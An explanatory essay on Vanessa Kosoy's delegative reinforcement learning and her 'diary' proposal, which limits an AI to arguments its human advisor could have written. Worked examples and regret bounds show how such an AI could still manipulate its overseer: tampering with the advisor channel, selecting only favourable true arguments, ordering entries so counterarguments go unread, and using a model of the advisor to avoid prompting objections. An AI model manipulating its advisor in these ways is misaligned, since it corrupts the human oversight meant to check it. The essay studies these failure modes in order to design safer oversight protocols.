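# Is an AI safe from manipulating its human advisor if it may use only arguments the advisor could have written?

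## What does it mean to limit an AI to arguments its advisor could have written?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. This is hard partly because a capable AI may have to explain its plans to someone who understands less than it does, and an explanation can persuade for bad reasons. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on alignment through mathematical learning theory, proposed that the AI may justify a plan only with an explanation that its human advisor could have produced. The advisor is the person the AI can ask to act in its place. Kosoy expected this restriction to give some protection against manipulation, provisionally defined here as influence that changes a person's judgement in a way that does not track the reasons available.

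The restriction, including the odd phrase "could have produced", grew out of her work on a different problem, how an AI can learn about an unfamiliar environment without doing irreparable damage.

### Learning by acting, and traps

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment it does not fully know and tries to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Theorists measure its performance by its regret, the gap between its expected total reward and that of the best possible policy in the same environment. By this measure, an agent has learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Agents usually achieve this by trial and error, trying everything many times and gradually settling on what works.

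This fails where there are traps, meaning actions or states whose harm cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. An agent earns a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second world is identical except that a and b swap roles, and the agent has no way to tell which world it is in before its first move. If it opens with a with probability p, it ruins itself with probability 1 − p in the original world and p in the swapped one, and at least one of those probabilities is a half or more. So any algorithm will, in expectation, lose about half or more of the available reward in at least one of the two worlds, and the loss grows with the number of rounds.

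Exploration does not help, because finding a trap this way means entering it, which is fatal. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, a plain-language commentary on her work, writes that such an agent will learn about the trap "the hard way".

Most published guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem of traps in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or treat earlier damage as given when scoring the next. Kosoy objects that neither approach works for an expensive spacecraft or for surgery, unless someone can build a simulation faithful enough to practise in. The agent needs to know something about the dangers beforehand. People have that knowledge for any task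 they can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. She proposes letting the AI learn it from a person during the work.

### Delegation

On each round the AI either acts or delegates, which means it lets the advisor choose that one action and learns from what the advisor does. An action has the same effect on the world whether the advisor or the AI takes it. Byrnes suggests picturing a person and an AI taking turns at the same keyboard, with the AI using it through a software interface. A person and a robot cooking soup side by side would not fit, because a human arm and a robot arm do not perform the same actions.

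Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in any situation, it has at least a small probability of taking a best action. The advisor may otherwise be slow, erratic and mediocre most of the time. Her earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made stronger assumptions. The advisor knew both the environment and the reward, while the AI knew neither. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy recalled that this version also required the advisor to be more likely to take the best action than any other. She wrote there that her method was to solve the problem under generous assumptions first and then relax them.

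The AI holds a set of hypotheses about both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. At intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and starts on the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether there is any hypothesis still in play under which the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If there is, the AI delegates, letting the advisor act instead. It then observes what the advisor does, updates its probabilities, and discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

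In the two-button world this works at once. Suppose the AI leans towards pressing a. If a were the trap, the advisor would never press it, so the check fails and the AI delegates. The advisor then presses a, which rules out the hypothesis that a is the trap. From then on the AI can press a by itself, having learned where the trap is without anyone falling in. Kosoy used this idea to prove a bound on regret that holds even when there are traps, for worlds with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

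The AI restricts itself to actions that it is fairly confident the human *could* take in that situation. Byrnes first wrote that it restricts itself to actions it has seen the human take, and Kosoy corrected him. The AI generalises from a model of the advisor, so it may do things the advisor has never done, provided the model gives the advisor some real chance of doing them.

### The reactor and the diary

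When Kosoy presented delegation as part of a wider research agenda, a commenter asked why anyone should believe in an advisor this reliable. The commenter argued that an advisor working alongside a powerful AI would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world, to avoid catastrophic actions. The commenter also asked whether Kosoy was counting on a method for making the AI transparent or on a gradual bootstrapping process.

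Kosoy restated the worry by noting that an agent's next action depends on both what it observes and its internal state, meaning what it remembers and is still working out. An advisor who takes over from an AI halfway through a plan lacks the internal state they would have had if they had worked alone. This is true even if the AI acted exactly as the advisor would have, because the reasoning behind its actions is hidden inside it. The advisor could in principle infer this reasoning from the record of past actions, but the computation is intractable. So it may be reasonable to assume that an advisor acts sensibly when working alone, but not when taking over an AI's unfinished plan.

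Kosoy's remedy was a diary in which the advisor writes down the reasoning behind a plan, as fully as possible, before acting on it. The diary counts as part of the environment, so the AI can read it. The AI must also keep the diary when it acts, so that whoever takes over can continue the plan. Kosoy added that one might build in a "cheap talk" assumption, meaning that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world. On a natural reading, this rules out side effects from the writing itself but not from someone reading it. A diary entry can still change what happens by changing the reader's mind, and this is how the AI would manipulate the advisor.

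The commenter thought that the diary dealt with part of the problem, but that the AI might also change the world in ways the advisor cannot follow. For example, it might carry out a plan to build a nuclear reactor when the advisor does not understand how reactors work. The AI could write the plan into the diary first, but the commenter suspected that this was just transparency under another name.

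The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI won't either. Kosoy was willing to call this transparency, and it interested her because nobody would have to add it as a separate technique.

That last step relies on the same check as the two buttons. The AI's situation now includes whatever is in the diary. If the diary is blank, the probability that the advisor starts pouring concrete for a reactor is effectively zero, so the AI may not do it. If the diary contains a clear account of the reactor, the probability is no longer zero and the AI can begin construction. But the AI has to write that account first, and writing is also an action subject to the check. The AI may therefore write only what the advisor might have written, including any argument for building the reactor.

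### The advisor's argument space

Another critic offered Kosoy a nastier example, in which an AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the world and has built a complicated gadget. The advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. The critic asked how delegation would help. Kosoy answered that the advisor would not do something strange and complicated without understanding it, so the AI could not either. The AI would have to explain the gadget in the diary, in terms the advisor finds both understandable and convincing. The explanation would also have to be one the advisor could have produced unaided. The set of all such explanations can be called the advisor's argument space.

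The limit protects the reader by ruling out texts that no human advisor would write. Without it, an AI with a good model of its reader could search an enormous range of texts for whichever one gets the reader to say yes, whether or not the text contains a reason. That text might be a page of near-nonsense whose rhythm happens to lower the reader's guard, or an argument so long and intricate that no person could have composed it.

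More formally, Kosoy's framework treats any *corrupt* state as a trap. A state is corrupt if the advisor, or the channel through which the AI hears from the advisor, has become unreliable. A diary entry that wrecked the advisor's judgement would lead to such a state. The advisor is assumed not to enter traps, so the advisor does not write such entries, and neither does an AI confined to what the advisor might write. This protection depends on the assumption, and people do sometimes talk themselves into terrible ideas while writing. Kosoy recognised that an advisor who is never corrupted is an idealisation, and she wanted later versions of the theory to allow for corruption at a low rate.

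An argument is one the advisor "could have written" if the advisor is able to produce it, whether or not the advisor believes it. An engineer who opposes building a reactor on a particular river can still write a competent case for building it there, so that case is inside the engineer's argument space. A short, surprising proof might convince the engineer within a minute and still be outside the space, because the engineer would never have found it.

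An argument the advisor could have written may still be false. The engineer might misremember a valve's pressure rating and write the wrong figure in good faith, so that figure would pass the check, while a correct result from a branch of physics the engineer has never met would fail it. Kosoy's early wording partly conflated what is true with what the advisor could have written. Writing about an AI that proposes changes to its own code, she suggested that its explanation would be honest *because* it came from the space of explanations the advisor might have produced. By 2019 she was calling the protection partial.

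The exchange also left unclear how the commenter's advisor, who does not understand reactors, could have written the explanation of one. Kosoy said elsewhere that the AI should emulate an improved version of the advisor and do what the advisor would do on their "best day". A generous reading would allow any argument the advisor might have worked out with enough time and patience, so the AI could explain a reactor. On a strict reading, the AI could not explain the reactor and would have to give it up, which is safe but makes the AI much less useful. The generous reading keeps the AI useful, but it also gives a manipulative AI more arguments to choose from. Kosoy said that the diary deserved a formal analysis, and until somebody supplies one, it remains a matter of judgement which arguments are allowed.

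### The same limit in Learning by Teaching

Kosoy used the limit in a second proposal, Learning by Teaching (LBT), in which an AI learns a person's values by giving advice and watching which changes in behaviour last. Watching alone is not enough, because people can only demonstrate preferences they are able to satisfy. Someone who turns down a $100 bet on a chess game against Kasparov may dislike chess, not want the money, or just expect to lose, and an AI that only watches cannot tell which. LBT involves two people, an operator who acts in the world and an advisor who gives the operator advice. The AI can leave both roles to them or take over either one. When it advises, it can test several guesses about what the operator wants by seeing which suggestions the operator takes up. If the operator's behaviour changes permanently, the AI treats the advice as having been useful. Some advice could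 corrupt the operator irreversibly, so the AI may give only advice that a human advisor could have given.

Neither the diary nor LBT is a finished design, and Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes another protocol for learning and acting on a user's values, called Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy herself raised the main objection to both proposals in 2019. An AI that obeys the limit can still present every argument the advisor could have thought of for a position and leave out all the arguments against it.

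## What has been proved about an AI that stays within its advisor's behaviour?

Kosoy has proved that an AI that takes only actions its advisor might take can avoid traps and still do nearly as well as the best possible policy. The theorems cover actions, states and rewards but not arguments, so the protection she expected for explanations in a diary is an informal extension of the mathematics. How far that extension can be trusted depends on what the theorems assume about the advisor.

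### Regret over a long horizon

Two of her three main results use a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. It has finite sets of states and actions, a starting state, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Kosoy makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives n rounds from now by γ^n, where γ is slightly below 1. The sum is scaled so that a perfect reward on every round gives a total of 1. The AI's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so with γ = 0.999999 it effectively plans over about a million rounds. Regret is the amount by which the AI's total falls short of the best possible policy's. In all three results it shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, but none of them guarantees much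 over a short horizon.

### When only the advisor sees the reward

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the AI never observes a reward, so it has to infer what is valuable from the advisor's choices. This works only if those choices carry information about value. Kosoy therefore assumes that the advisor takes worse actions less often, by a specified margin. The loss of an action is the value that someone gives up by taking it now, even if they play perfectly from then on. The advisor must satisfy

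probability of an action ≤ e^(−β × loss) × probability of the advisor's most likely action.

The number β measures how rational the advisor is. When β is zero, the advisor may choose at random, and as β rises, serious mistakes become exponentially rarer. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon in rounds, so the advisor has to be more careful when more future rounds are at stake.

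A reader of the post objected that such an advisor always has some chance of stepping into a trap, so the AI would too, and its losses would grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy, but that in her setting the advisor and the AI both adapt to the horizon, and the chance of entering a trap shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

Each of the AI's hypotheses describes the environment, the rewards and the advisor's behaviour. Before acting, the AI calculates the expected loss of each action, weighting the hypotheses by their current probabilities. It takes the action with the smallest expected loss if that loss is below 1/(β × t^(1/3)). Otherwise it delegates to the advisor and updates its probabilities based on what the advisor does. Kosoy proves that, with finitely many hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is at most of order t^(2/3) and regret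 goes to zero. If β grows in proportion to t, the total reward lost over n rounds is of order n^(2/3).

A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explained where the exponent comes from. Suppose the threshold is 1/(β × t^(1/x)) for some x. The AI acts alone on most of the t rounds and may lose up to the threshold on each, for a total of up to about t^(1 − 1/x)/β. It delegates on about t^(2/x) rounds and loses about 1/β on each because the advisor is imperfect, for a total of about t^(2/x)/β. Raising the threshold increases the first loss and reduces the second. The best choice of x makes the two exponents equal, which gives x = 3 and a total loss of about t^(2/3)/β. This loss vanishes only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

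### The three-action example

Kosoy illustrated the result with a world that has three actions. Action 0 is a trap that makes every later reward 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1, and neither has any lasting effect. The AI does not know which action is which, so it starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles to the actions.

For example, with a horizon of a million rounds and β at 100,000, the worst advisor that the assumption allows behaves as follows. Action 0 destroys the entire future, a loss of 1, so the advisor takes it with probability at most e^(−100,000), which is effectively never. Action 1 wastes only one round in a million, so the advisor has little reason to avoid it and takes it about 90% as often as action 2. The advisor therefore takes action 2 on about 52.5% of rounds and action 1 on about 47.5%, and on its own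 scores about 0.525 out of a possible 1. If β grows only slightly faster than the theorem requires, that score approaches one half as the horizon lengthens.

If the AI delegates for the first 10,000 rounds and counts the advisor's actions, it should see action 2 about 5,250 times and action 1 about 4,750 times. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the counts by about 100, so a gap of 500 is strong evidence of which action the advisor prefers. The AI then takes action 2 forever. It misses about 4,750 rewards while learning, less than half a percent of those available, so it earns about 0.995. It does this without ever seeing a reward. The advisor already knew which action was best but chose it inconsistently, and the AI does better only by choosing it consistently.

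Kosoy pointed out that the AI does all its delegating at the start only because this world has a single state outside the trap. In a larger world, it would delegate again whenever it reached an unfamiliar situation.

The theorem assumes that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment, an assumption Kosoy called unrealistic. She also proved a version for an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. If those beliefs are well calibrated under the AI's prior, the AI comes to do as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs. Where the advisor is wrong about the world, this version doesn't guarantee that the AI will do any better.

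### A merely sane advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) let the AI see the reward directly. The advisor no longer has to reveal what is valuable, only what is safe, so Kosoy could assume much less about the advisor. She calls an advisor ε-sane if it avoids traps and, in any situation, takes a nearly optimal action with probability at least ε.

In the three-action world, an advisor who takes action 1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and action 2 in the other would qualify if ε is suitably small. Acting alone, this advisor would get an average reward of 0.01. An AI that settled on the advisor's favourite action, as in the previous example, would get none. But an AI that can see rewards needs only to watch until the advisor first takes action 2, which takes about 100 rounds on average. It then knows that action 2 is safe and gives a reward.

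Using the check described earlier, the AI delegates whenever some hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the advisor no chance of taking the planned action. The regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), or a total loss of order n^(3/4) over n rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 lost rewards over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the more demanding advisor of the inverse setting.

The proof step that Michael Cohen quoted in a comment on the post assumes only that the AI can reach every state from the *starting* state. A trap meets that condition because the AI can enter it, even though it can never leave. So Cohen was wrong to suspect that the result applies only to worlds in which the AI can reach any state from any other, which would exclude traps and make the theorem pointless.

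### What the 2019 bound depends on

Kosoy's 2019 paper proves the same rate for the same kind of advisor and shows what the regret depends on. With N hypotheses and A available actions, regret is less than

C × [N^6 × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here C is an unspecified constant and τ measures how bad an ordinary, recoverable mistake can be. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound. Making the advisor ten times less likely to take the best action multiplies the bound by at most 1.8. The number of states does not appear in the bound.

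The paper also bounds the number of times the AI delegates, at an order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Over a million rounds, that is about 30 times, before multiplying by constants that can be large. The AI delegates only when it is unsure whether the advisor would ever take some action, so it learns something about which hypothesis is true by watching the advisor choose. Each delegation reduces the AI's uncertainty by at least some minimum amount on average, and the AI starts with a limited amount, so it must eventually stop delegating.

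These worst-case guarantees are informative only over long horizons. Regret can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more adds no information. In the three-action world with six hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and C set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only when the horizon reaches about 17 million rounds, even though an AI in that world could learn what it needs in about a hundred.

The result also requires the designer to fix the horizon in advance, because the AI's thresholds depend on it. Discarding improbable hypotheses lets the AI take calculated risks, but it will occasionally discard the true one, after which the check may fail to protect the AI. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis shrinks as the horizon grows, and the bound allows for it.

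The hypotheses must also include the true description of the world and of the advisor, a condition known as realizability. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes considers this impossible in a complex real environment, partly because a complete description of the world would have to include the computer running the AI. Kosoy has worked with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can make predictions about only some parts of the world.

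The condition most relevant to manipulation is that the advisor's probability of entering a trap must be *exactly* zero. When a critic asked about a trap that the human demonstrator enters with probability one in a billion, Kosoy agreed that her 2019 theorem would put no limit on the AI's probability of entering it. The AI checks only whether the advisor might take an action, so an action the advisor takes once in a billion rounds can become one the AI takes every time. Kosoy added that she could easily extend the theorem to an advisor who sometimes takes unsafe actions, provided the advisor is far less likely to take them than to take the best action.

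### Corruption

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives three examples of how the advisor, or the channel from the advisor, can become corrupt: someone sabotages the channel, the AI manipulates the advisor, or a different entity takes the advisor's place. The formal treatment handles all three the same way. It marks certain histories or states as corrupt and does not require the advisor to behave well after a corrupt history or state has occurred.

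In that first version, the advisor had to be extremely averse to corruption, behaving as if the AI would follow the worst possible policy after it occurred. Kosoy considered this requirement much too strong. The definition also required that some policy could avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the value.

The sane-advisor version is cleaner. Kosoy divides the states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones, starts the AI in an uncorrupt state, and assumes four things about every uncorrupt state:

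- No action the advisor might take leads to a corrupt state.
- No action the advisor might take loses long-term value.
- The advisor takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than ε.
- At least one action that is very close to optimal is certain not to lead to a corrupt state.

In corrupt states, the advisor may do anything and the reward signal may be false. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single inescapable state that gives zero reward. Corruption is then another trap, and the earlier theorem applies at the same rate, provided that any two hypotheses assign the same reward to every situation that is uncorrupt under both.

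So an AI that could collect a huge false reward by tampering with its advisor will, with high probability, not do it, because the tampering would have to begin with an action that the advisor would never take. Kosoy left this result out of the 2019 paper for lack of space. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate, wrote in an announcement, *New paper* (2019), that the result ensures under certain assumptions that tampering never happens. "Never" is slightly too strong, because the AI may discard the true hypothesis, but the probability of early corruption goes to zero as the horizon grows.

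A follow-up note, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, also allows for partial corruption, in which the advisor's judgement is off by a limited amount. The guarantee still holds if the advisor's reluctance about the steps leading there outweighs the later misjudgement. Of Kosoy's published definitions for delegation, this one comes closest to describing someone whom an AI gradually leads astray, though it still requires the advisor to sense the danger along the way.

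### What Kosoy has relaxed

Forbidding the advisor to lose long-term value is a strong requirement. Suppose there is a small chance every day that somebody will release a dangerous AI. Each day of delay then loses some long-term value, so an advisor who meets the requirement must already be taking the best possible steps to prevent the release, and would hardly need help. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* addresses this by dividing the uncorrupt states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must meet the old conditions in safe states but may lose some long-term value in dangerous ones. The regret bound depends on the rate of this loss and on how long the best policy would take to end the danger. In some cases the AI averts the catastrophe with probability close to 1 even though the advisor alone would fail.

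A later protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, drops the assumption that the person avoids traps. The AI only has to do no worse than the person would unaided, judged by the person's own expectations. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy described the protocol's assumptions as weaker than those of either delegative setting. Another commenter pointed out that the person must still give well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success, and someone who has heard only one side of a case may fail to do so.

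Kosoy has also suggested limiting how far the AI's behaviour may differ statistically from the advisor's. If the advisor loses long-term value only slowly, an AI that stays close enough to the advisor should also lose it slowly. She expected this to cover gradual changes, such as a drift in the advisor's values, which a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states cannot represent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an AI that can ask a possibly suboptimal mentor for help. The AI's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe on each round, so an AI that is 99% safe on every round scores only 0.37 after a hundred rounds.

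### From actions to arguments

None of these results mentions a diary, a sentence or a reader, but one could try to apply them to the diary by treating each keystroke as an action and the text so far as part of the state. The number of actions then stays small, and the number of possible texts does not matter because the bound does not depend on the number of states. The hypotheses would have to include an accurate model of how this particular person writes and reacts to what they read, which nobody knows how to supply. With such a model, the AI would type only what the advisor might type at that point, and under the four assumptions it would almost certainly not corrupt the advisor.

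For the diary, the most important assumption, which the proof makes without proving, is that nothing the advisor might do in an uncorrupt state leads to a corrupt one. This means no text the advisor might produce, one step at a time, could ruin the reader's judgement. If this were true, one-sided selection would also be harmless, because each entry would leave the reader uncorrupt for the next. If it is false, the theorem offers no protection and no estimate of the damage.

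The engineer is deciding whether to build a reactor beside a river. The diary gives ten accurate reasons for building it there, all of which the engineer might have written, but leaves out the flood records. The formalism cannot represent this omission. It does not distinguish true arguments from false ones, or record what an argument supports or what a fair account would contain. Only what the engineer might do after reading the diary matters in the model. If the engineer might now approve a reactor that will flood, the engineer has become an unsafe guide and the diary has led to a corrupt state. But the engineer could have written every entry in the diary, so the assumption was false for this engineer from the start.

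Byrnes is suspicious of this kind of proof in general. A theorem about regret can imply that an AI will not resist being switched off even if the theorem doesn't mention off-switches, and he wrote that the solution seemed "magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy replied that a proof in cryptography can also cover every possible attack without listing any, so long as its mathematical assumptions hold. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers have good reason to trust their assumptions, because they have spent decades trying to break them. The diary relies on an assumption about people, that nobody can be misled by a series of statements they might have written themselves. Kosoy's own objection is a reason to think it is false.

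## How can arguments that are each allowed add up to manipulation?

In the 2019 exchange about the paperclip gadget, Kosoy called the diary's limit on explanations "insufficient in itself", because the AI can write down all the arguments for a position and none of those against it. She made the same objection to Learning by Teaching that year. Both times she proposed strengthening the protection with ideas from debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge.

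In the diary proposal, one-sided selection of arguments could lead the advisor to approve a bad plan. In LBT, it could also distort what the AI learns from lasting changes in the operator's behaviour. An operator who has heard only the case for a change may well change permanently, and the AI would then attribute to the operator a preference that its own selection had produced.

### Twenty considerations

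Kosoy gave no numbers. The worked example here and the calculations that build on it illustrate her point, but she did not publish them.

The engineer is again deciding whether to build a reactor beside a river, and at first thinks the site is equally likely to be good or bad (odds of 1 to 1). Twenty true considerations bear on the question, and the engineer could have written any of them. Ten favour the site, and each of these is twice as likely to hold if the site is good as if it is bad. The other ten oppose it, and each is twice as likely to hold if the site is bad. The considerations are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the site was good, learning one would give no information about the others.

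Under Bayes' rule, each favourable consideration doubles the odds that the site is good and each opposing one halves them. An engineer who takes all twenty into account returns to even odds, since 2^10 × (1/2)^10 = 1. An engineer who reads only the ten in favour, and takes them at face value, ends up at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. This engineer is 99.9% confident that the site is good, although the twenty considerations together support only 50% confidence.

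Each entry has only a modest effect. The first one moves the engineer from 50% to 67%, which is a reasonable response to a good argument. The AI can also include some of the opposing considerations. With all ten favourable considerations and five of the opposing ones, the odds are 32 to 1, or 97%. With eight of the opposing ones, they are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

Real arguments overlap more than this. The site may have good road access and good rail access because it is flat and close to a town, so counting both at full strength exaggerates the case. If the ten favourable entries amount to only three independent ones, a reader who notices this reaches odds of 8 to 1. A reader might also suspect that something is missing and discount the whole diary. Overlap and suspicion both shrink the effect, but the AI can still push the odds in the direction it chooses.

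### A limit on each entry

Kosoy did not specify in either comment what the limit applies to, and this determines whether it would stop the ten-entry diary. A *per-entry limit* requires each entry to be one the advisor might have written at that point, while a *whole-text limit* requires the same of the complete diary. Her 2019 algorithm checks actions one at a time, so the per-entry limit is the more natural extension.

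Suppose that the engineer, writing alone, is equally likely to make the next entry for or against the site, whatever came before, and that the AI may write only entries that the engineer had at least a 1 in 100 chance of writing next. Each favourable entry has a 1 in 2 chance, so it is allowed. The AI can therefore write ten favourable entries in a row in the diary, although the engineer alone would do so with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

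Applying the check to the particular consideration, and not just to the side it supports, makes little difference. If the engineer picks at random from the unused considerations, each unused one has a 1 in 20 chance of being picked first and a 1 in 11 chance of being picked tenth. All ten favourable entries still pass, although the engineer's chance of starting with those ten, in any order, is now 1 in 184,756.

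The per-entry limit works better if the advisor is reluctant to give only one side. Suppose the engineer grows uneasy about writing only favourable entries, so the chance of another one halves each time, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 and so on. The sixth favourable entry, at 1 in 64, is allowed, but the seventh, at 1 in 128, is not, so the AI has to bring up something on the other side. By then the odds are already 64 to 1. The limit helps only a little, because it makes the AI only as fair as the engineer would be at their most careless.

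### A limit on the whole text

A whole-text limit of 1 in 100 would block the ten favourable entries, since the engineer writes them only once in 1,024 diaries. But it would also block every other sequence of ten entries, including one that alternates between for and against, because each has the same probability. If the choice and order of the considerations also count, and the engineer draws them at random, every possible ten-entry diary has a probability of about 1 in 670 billion, and counting the exact wording makes it lower still. Because any particular long text is improbable, a limit on exact texts would prevent the AI from keeping a diary at all.

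The designer could instead apply the limit to some feature of the text, such as its balance. Under the coin-flip assumption, about a quarter of the engineer's ten-entry diaries would have five entries on each side, and just over 1% would have nine or more in favour. A rule against diaries more lopsided than nine to one would still let the AI write nine entries for the site and one against, which gives odds of 2^8, or 256 to 1, in favour of the site. Those odds are lower than the 1,024 to 1 from ten favourable entries, but the engineer would still be 99.6% sure and would probably build the reactor.

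Longer diaries make this worse. If there were enough independent considerations to fill a hundred entries, the same rule would allow 62 in favour and 38 against. The surplus of 24 favourable entries would give odds of about 17 million to 1. Counting entries also ignores their strength, so the AI could meet any quota of counterarguments with weak ones.

Real advisors also often write one-sided notes, such as proposals and memos defending a decision, and the diary is a natural place for this kind of writing. Suppose that in one diary out of five the engineer picks a side first and argues only for that side, choosing the reactor half the time. About 10% of the engineer's diaries will then consist of ten entries favouring the reactor, so the AI can write such a diary without breaking even a strict rule about balance.

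When the engineer writes a memo listing ten reasons for a site, though, the engineer has normally considered the reasons against it and found them weaker. That judgement doesn't appear in the text. An AI can write the same memo without weighing the reasons against the site, or after finding them stronger. A limit on what the text contains doesn't rule out either case, because the text is identical to the engineer's.

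### Quantilizers

Kosoy thought a better version of her formalism would borrow from *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 as a research fellow at MIRI. An ordinary maximising agent takes whichever action scores highest, however strange it is. A quantilizer, as MIRI describes it, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. A quantilizer asked to reduce cancer rates would be unlikely to do so by spreading another fatal disease, because a human would hardly ever do that.

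The bound on harm takes only a few lines to derive. Let p(x) be the probability that the advisor writes diary x, and let c(x) be the harm that x would do, which is never negative. A quantilizer with fraction q keeps the highest-ranked diaries, whose probabilities under p add up to q, and drops the rest. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it multiplies each of them by 1/q. So its probability Q(x) of writing any given diary is never more than p(x)/q, and

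expected harm = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x) c(x).

The sum on the right is the expected harm if the advisor writes the diary. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the advisor would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The main attraction of this bound is that it holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. It does require that c(x) is never negative, because if some diaries prevented harm, dropping them could push the total above the bound.

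This also solves the problem with long texts. A quantilizer can write a diary that had a probability of 1 in 670 billion to begin with, because the bound limits only the factor by which a text's probability increases. Kosoy mentioned a similar measure, infinity-Rényi divergence, for her own suggested limit on how far the AI may depart from the advisor. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which one distribution exceeds another. For a quantilizer, that factor is at most 1/q.

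The bound gives less protection when the harm comes from one-sided selection. In the example of the engineer who flips a coin for each entry, suppose the AI ranks diaries by how strongly they favour the site. The top 1% all have nine or ten favourable entries out of ten, so a 0.01-quantilizer always writes such a diary, and the engineer always ends up with odds of at least 256 to 1. A 0.1-quantilizer always writes at least seven favourable entries, for odds of at least 16 to 1. Both results are within the bound. The engineer would write nine or more favourable entries about 1% of the time, and the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to make that a hundred times as likely, so it can happen every time.

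So the guarantee depends on how often the advisor makes mistakes that the AI's utility function doesn't penalise. *When to use quantilization* supports the assumption behind the guarantee with the intuition that a teacher may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. People often make the mistake of presenting only one side of a case, and a quantilizer may make it far more often than they do unless its utility function already penalises it.

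Applying quantilization to each entry separately is worse. An AI that always picks from the favourable half of the possible next entries has q = 1/2, so it at most doubles the probability of any entry. Over ten entries, it can make a particular sequence up to 1,024 times as probable. MIRI reports more generally that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a policy for many steps at once, and represents the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward function. For a diary, the state would have to record everything written so far, because the harm comes from the combination of entries rather than from any single one.

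### Could the advisor fill in what is missing?

A good reply to Kosoy's objection is that the advisor could think of the missing counterarguments unaided, since they, like the arguments the AI may use, are ones the advisor could have produced. An engineer who knows that the river floods does not need to read it in a diary. Breakey (2023) gives this some support in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, which is about persuading people by leaving out true evidence. He argues that omitting something the listener already knows is not plausibly manipulation, because the listener can be expected to bring it up.

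But on the generous reading that makes the diary useful, the advisor's argument space contains much more than the advisor already knows. The AI can find the ten favourable arguments in a moment. If the engineer needs a week to find each of the ten opposing arguments and must decide in five weeks, the engineer will have found only five of them and will decide at odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the reactor. The reply also implies that the engineer has little use for the AI's explanation, because an engineer who could easily think of all the arguments against the reactor could presumably think of the arguments for it as well.

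A second difficulty is that what people think of depends on what they have just read. After ten entries about rail links, grid connections and the local workforce, the engineer may never think of water. The AI needs a good model of the engineer anyway to obey the limit, and it could use that model to choose entries that are unlikely to remind the engineer of water, and to predict which counterarguments the engineer will miss.

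The order of the arguments can matter even when the AI leaves nothing out. It makes no difference to someone who reads all twenty entries and multiplies the odds correctly, but people tend to stop reading once they feel sure. If the engineer starts building once the odds reach 100 to 1, seven favourable entries at the top of the diary are enough, and all ten counterarguments further down can go unread. Breakey would not excuse this, because he counts evidence in the fine print as suppressed if the persuader put it there so that readers would miss it.

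The reply probably holds for small, familiar decisions, because the advisor has the counterarguments ready and the stakes are too low to justify much effort by anyone. It is weakest for long, unfamiliar plans, which are the ones Kosoy introduced the diary for.

### Arguments the advisor could not have found

Kosoy's objection concerns counterarguments that the AI was allowed to write and left out. A separate problem arises when the decisive counterargument is one the advisor could not have written, so the AI may not use it. Suppose that sediment in the river will corrode the reactor's cooling pipes through chemistry that the engineer doesn't know and would not work out. The diary could present all twenty considerations in perfect balance, and the engineer would still give a 50% chance of success to a plan that is certain to fail.

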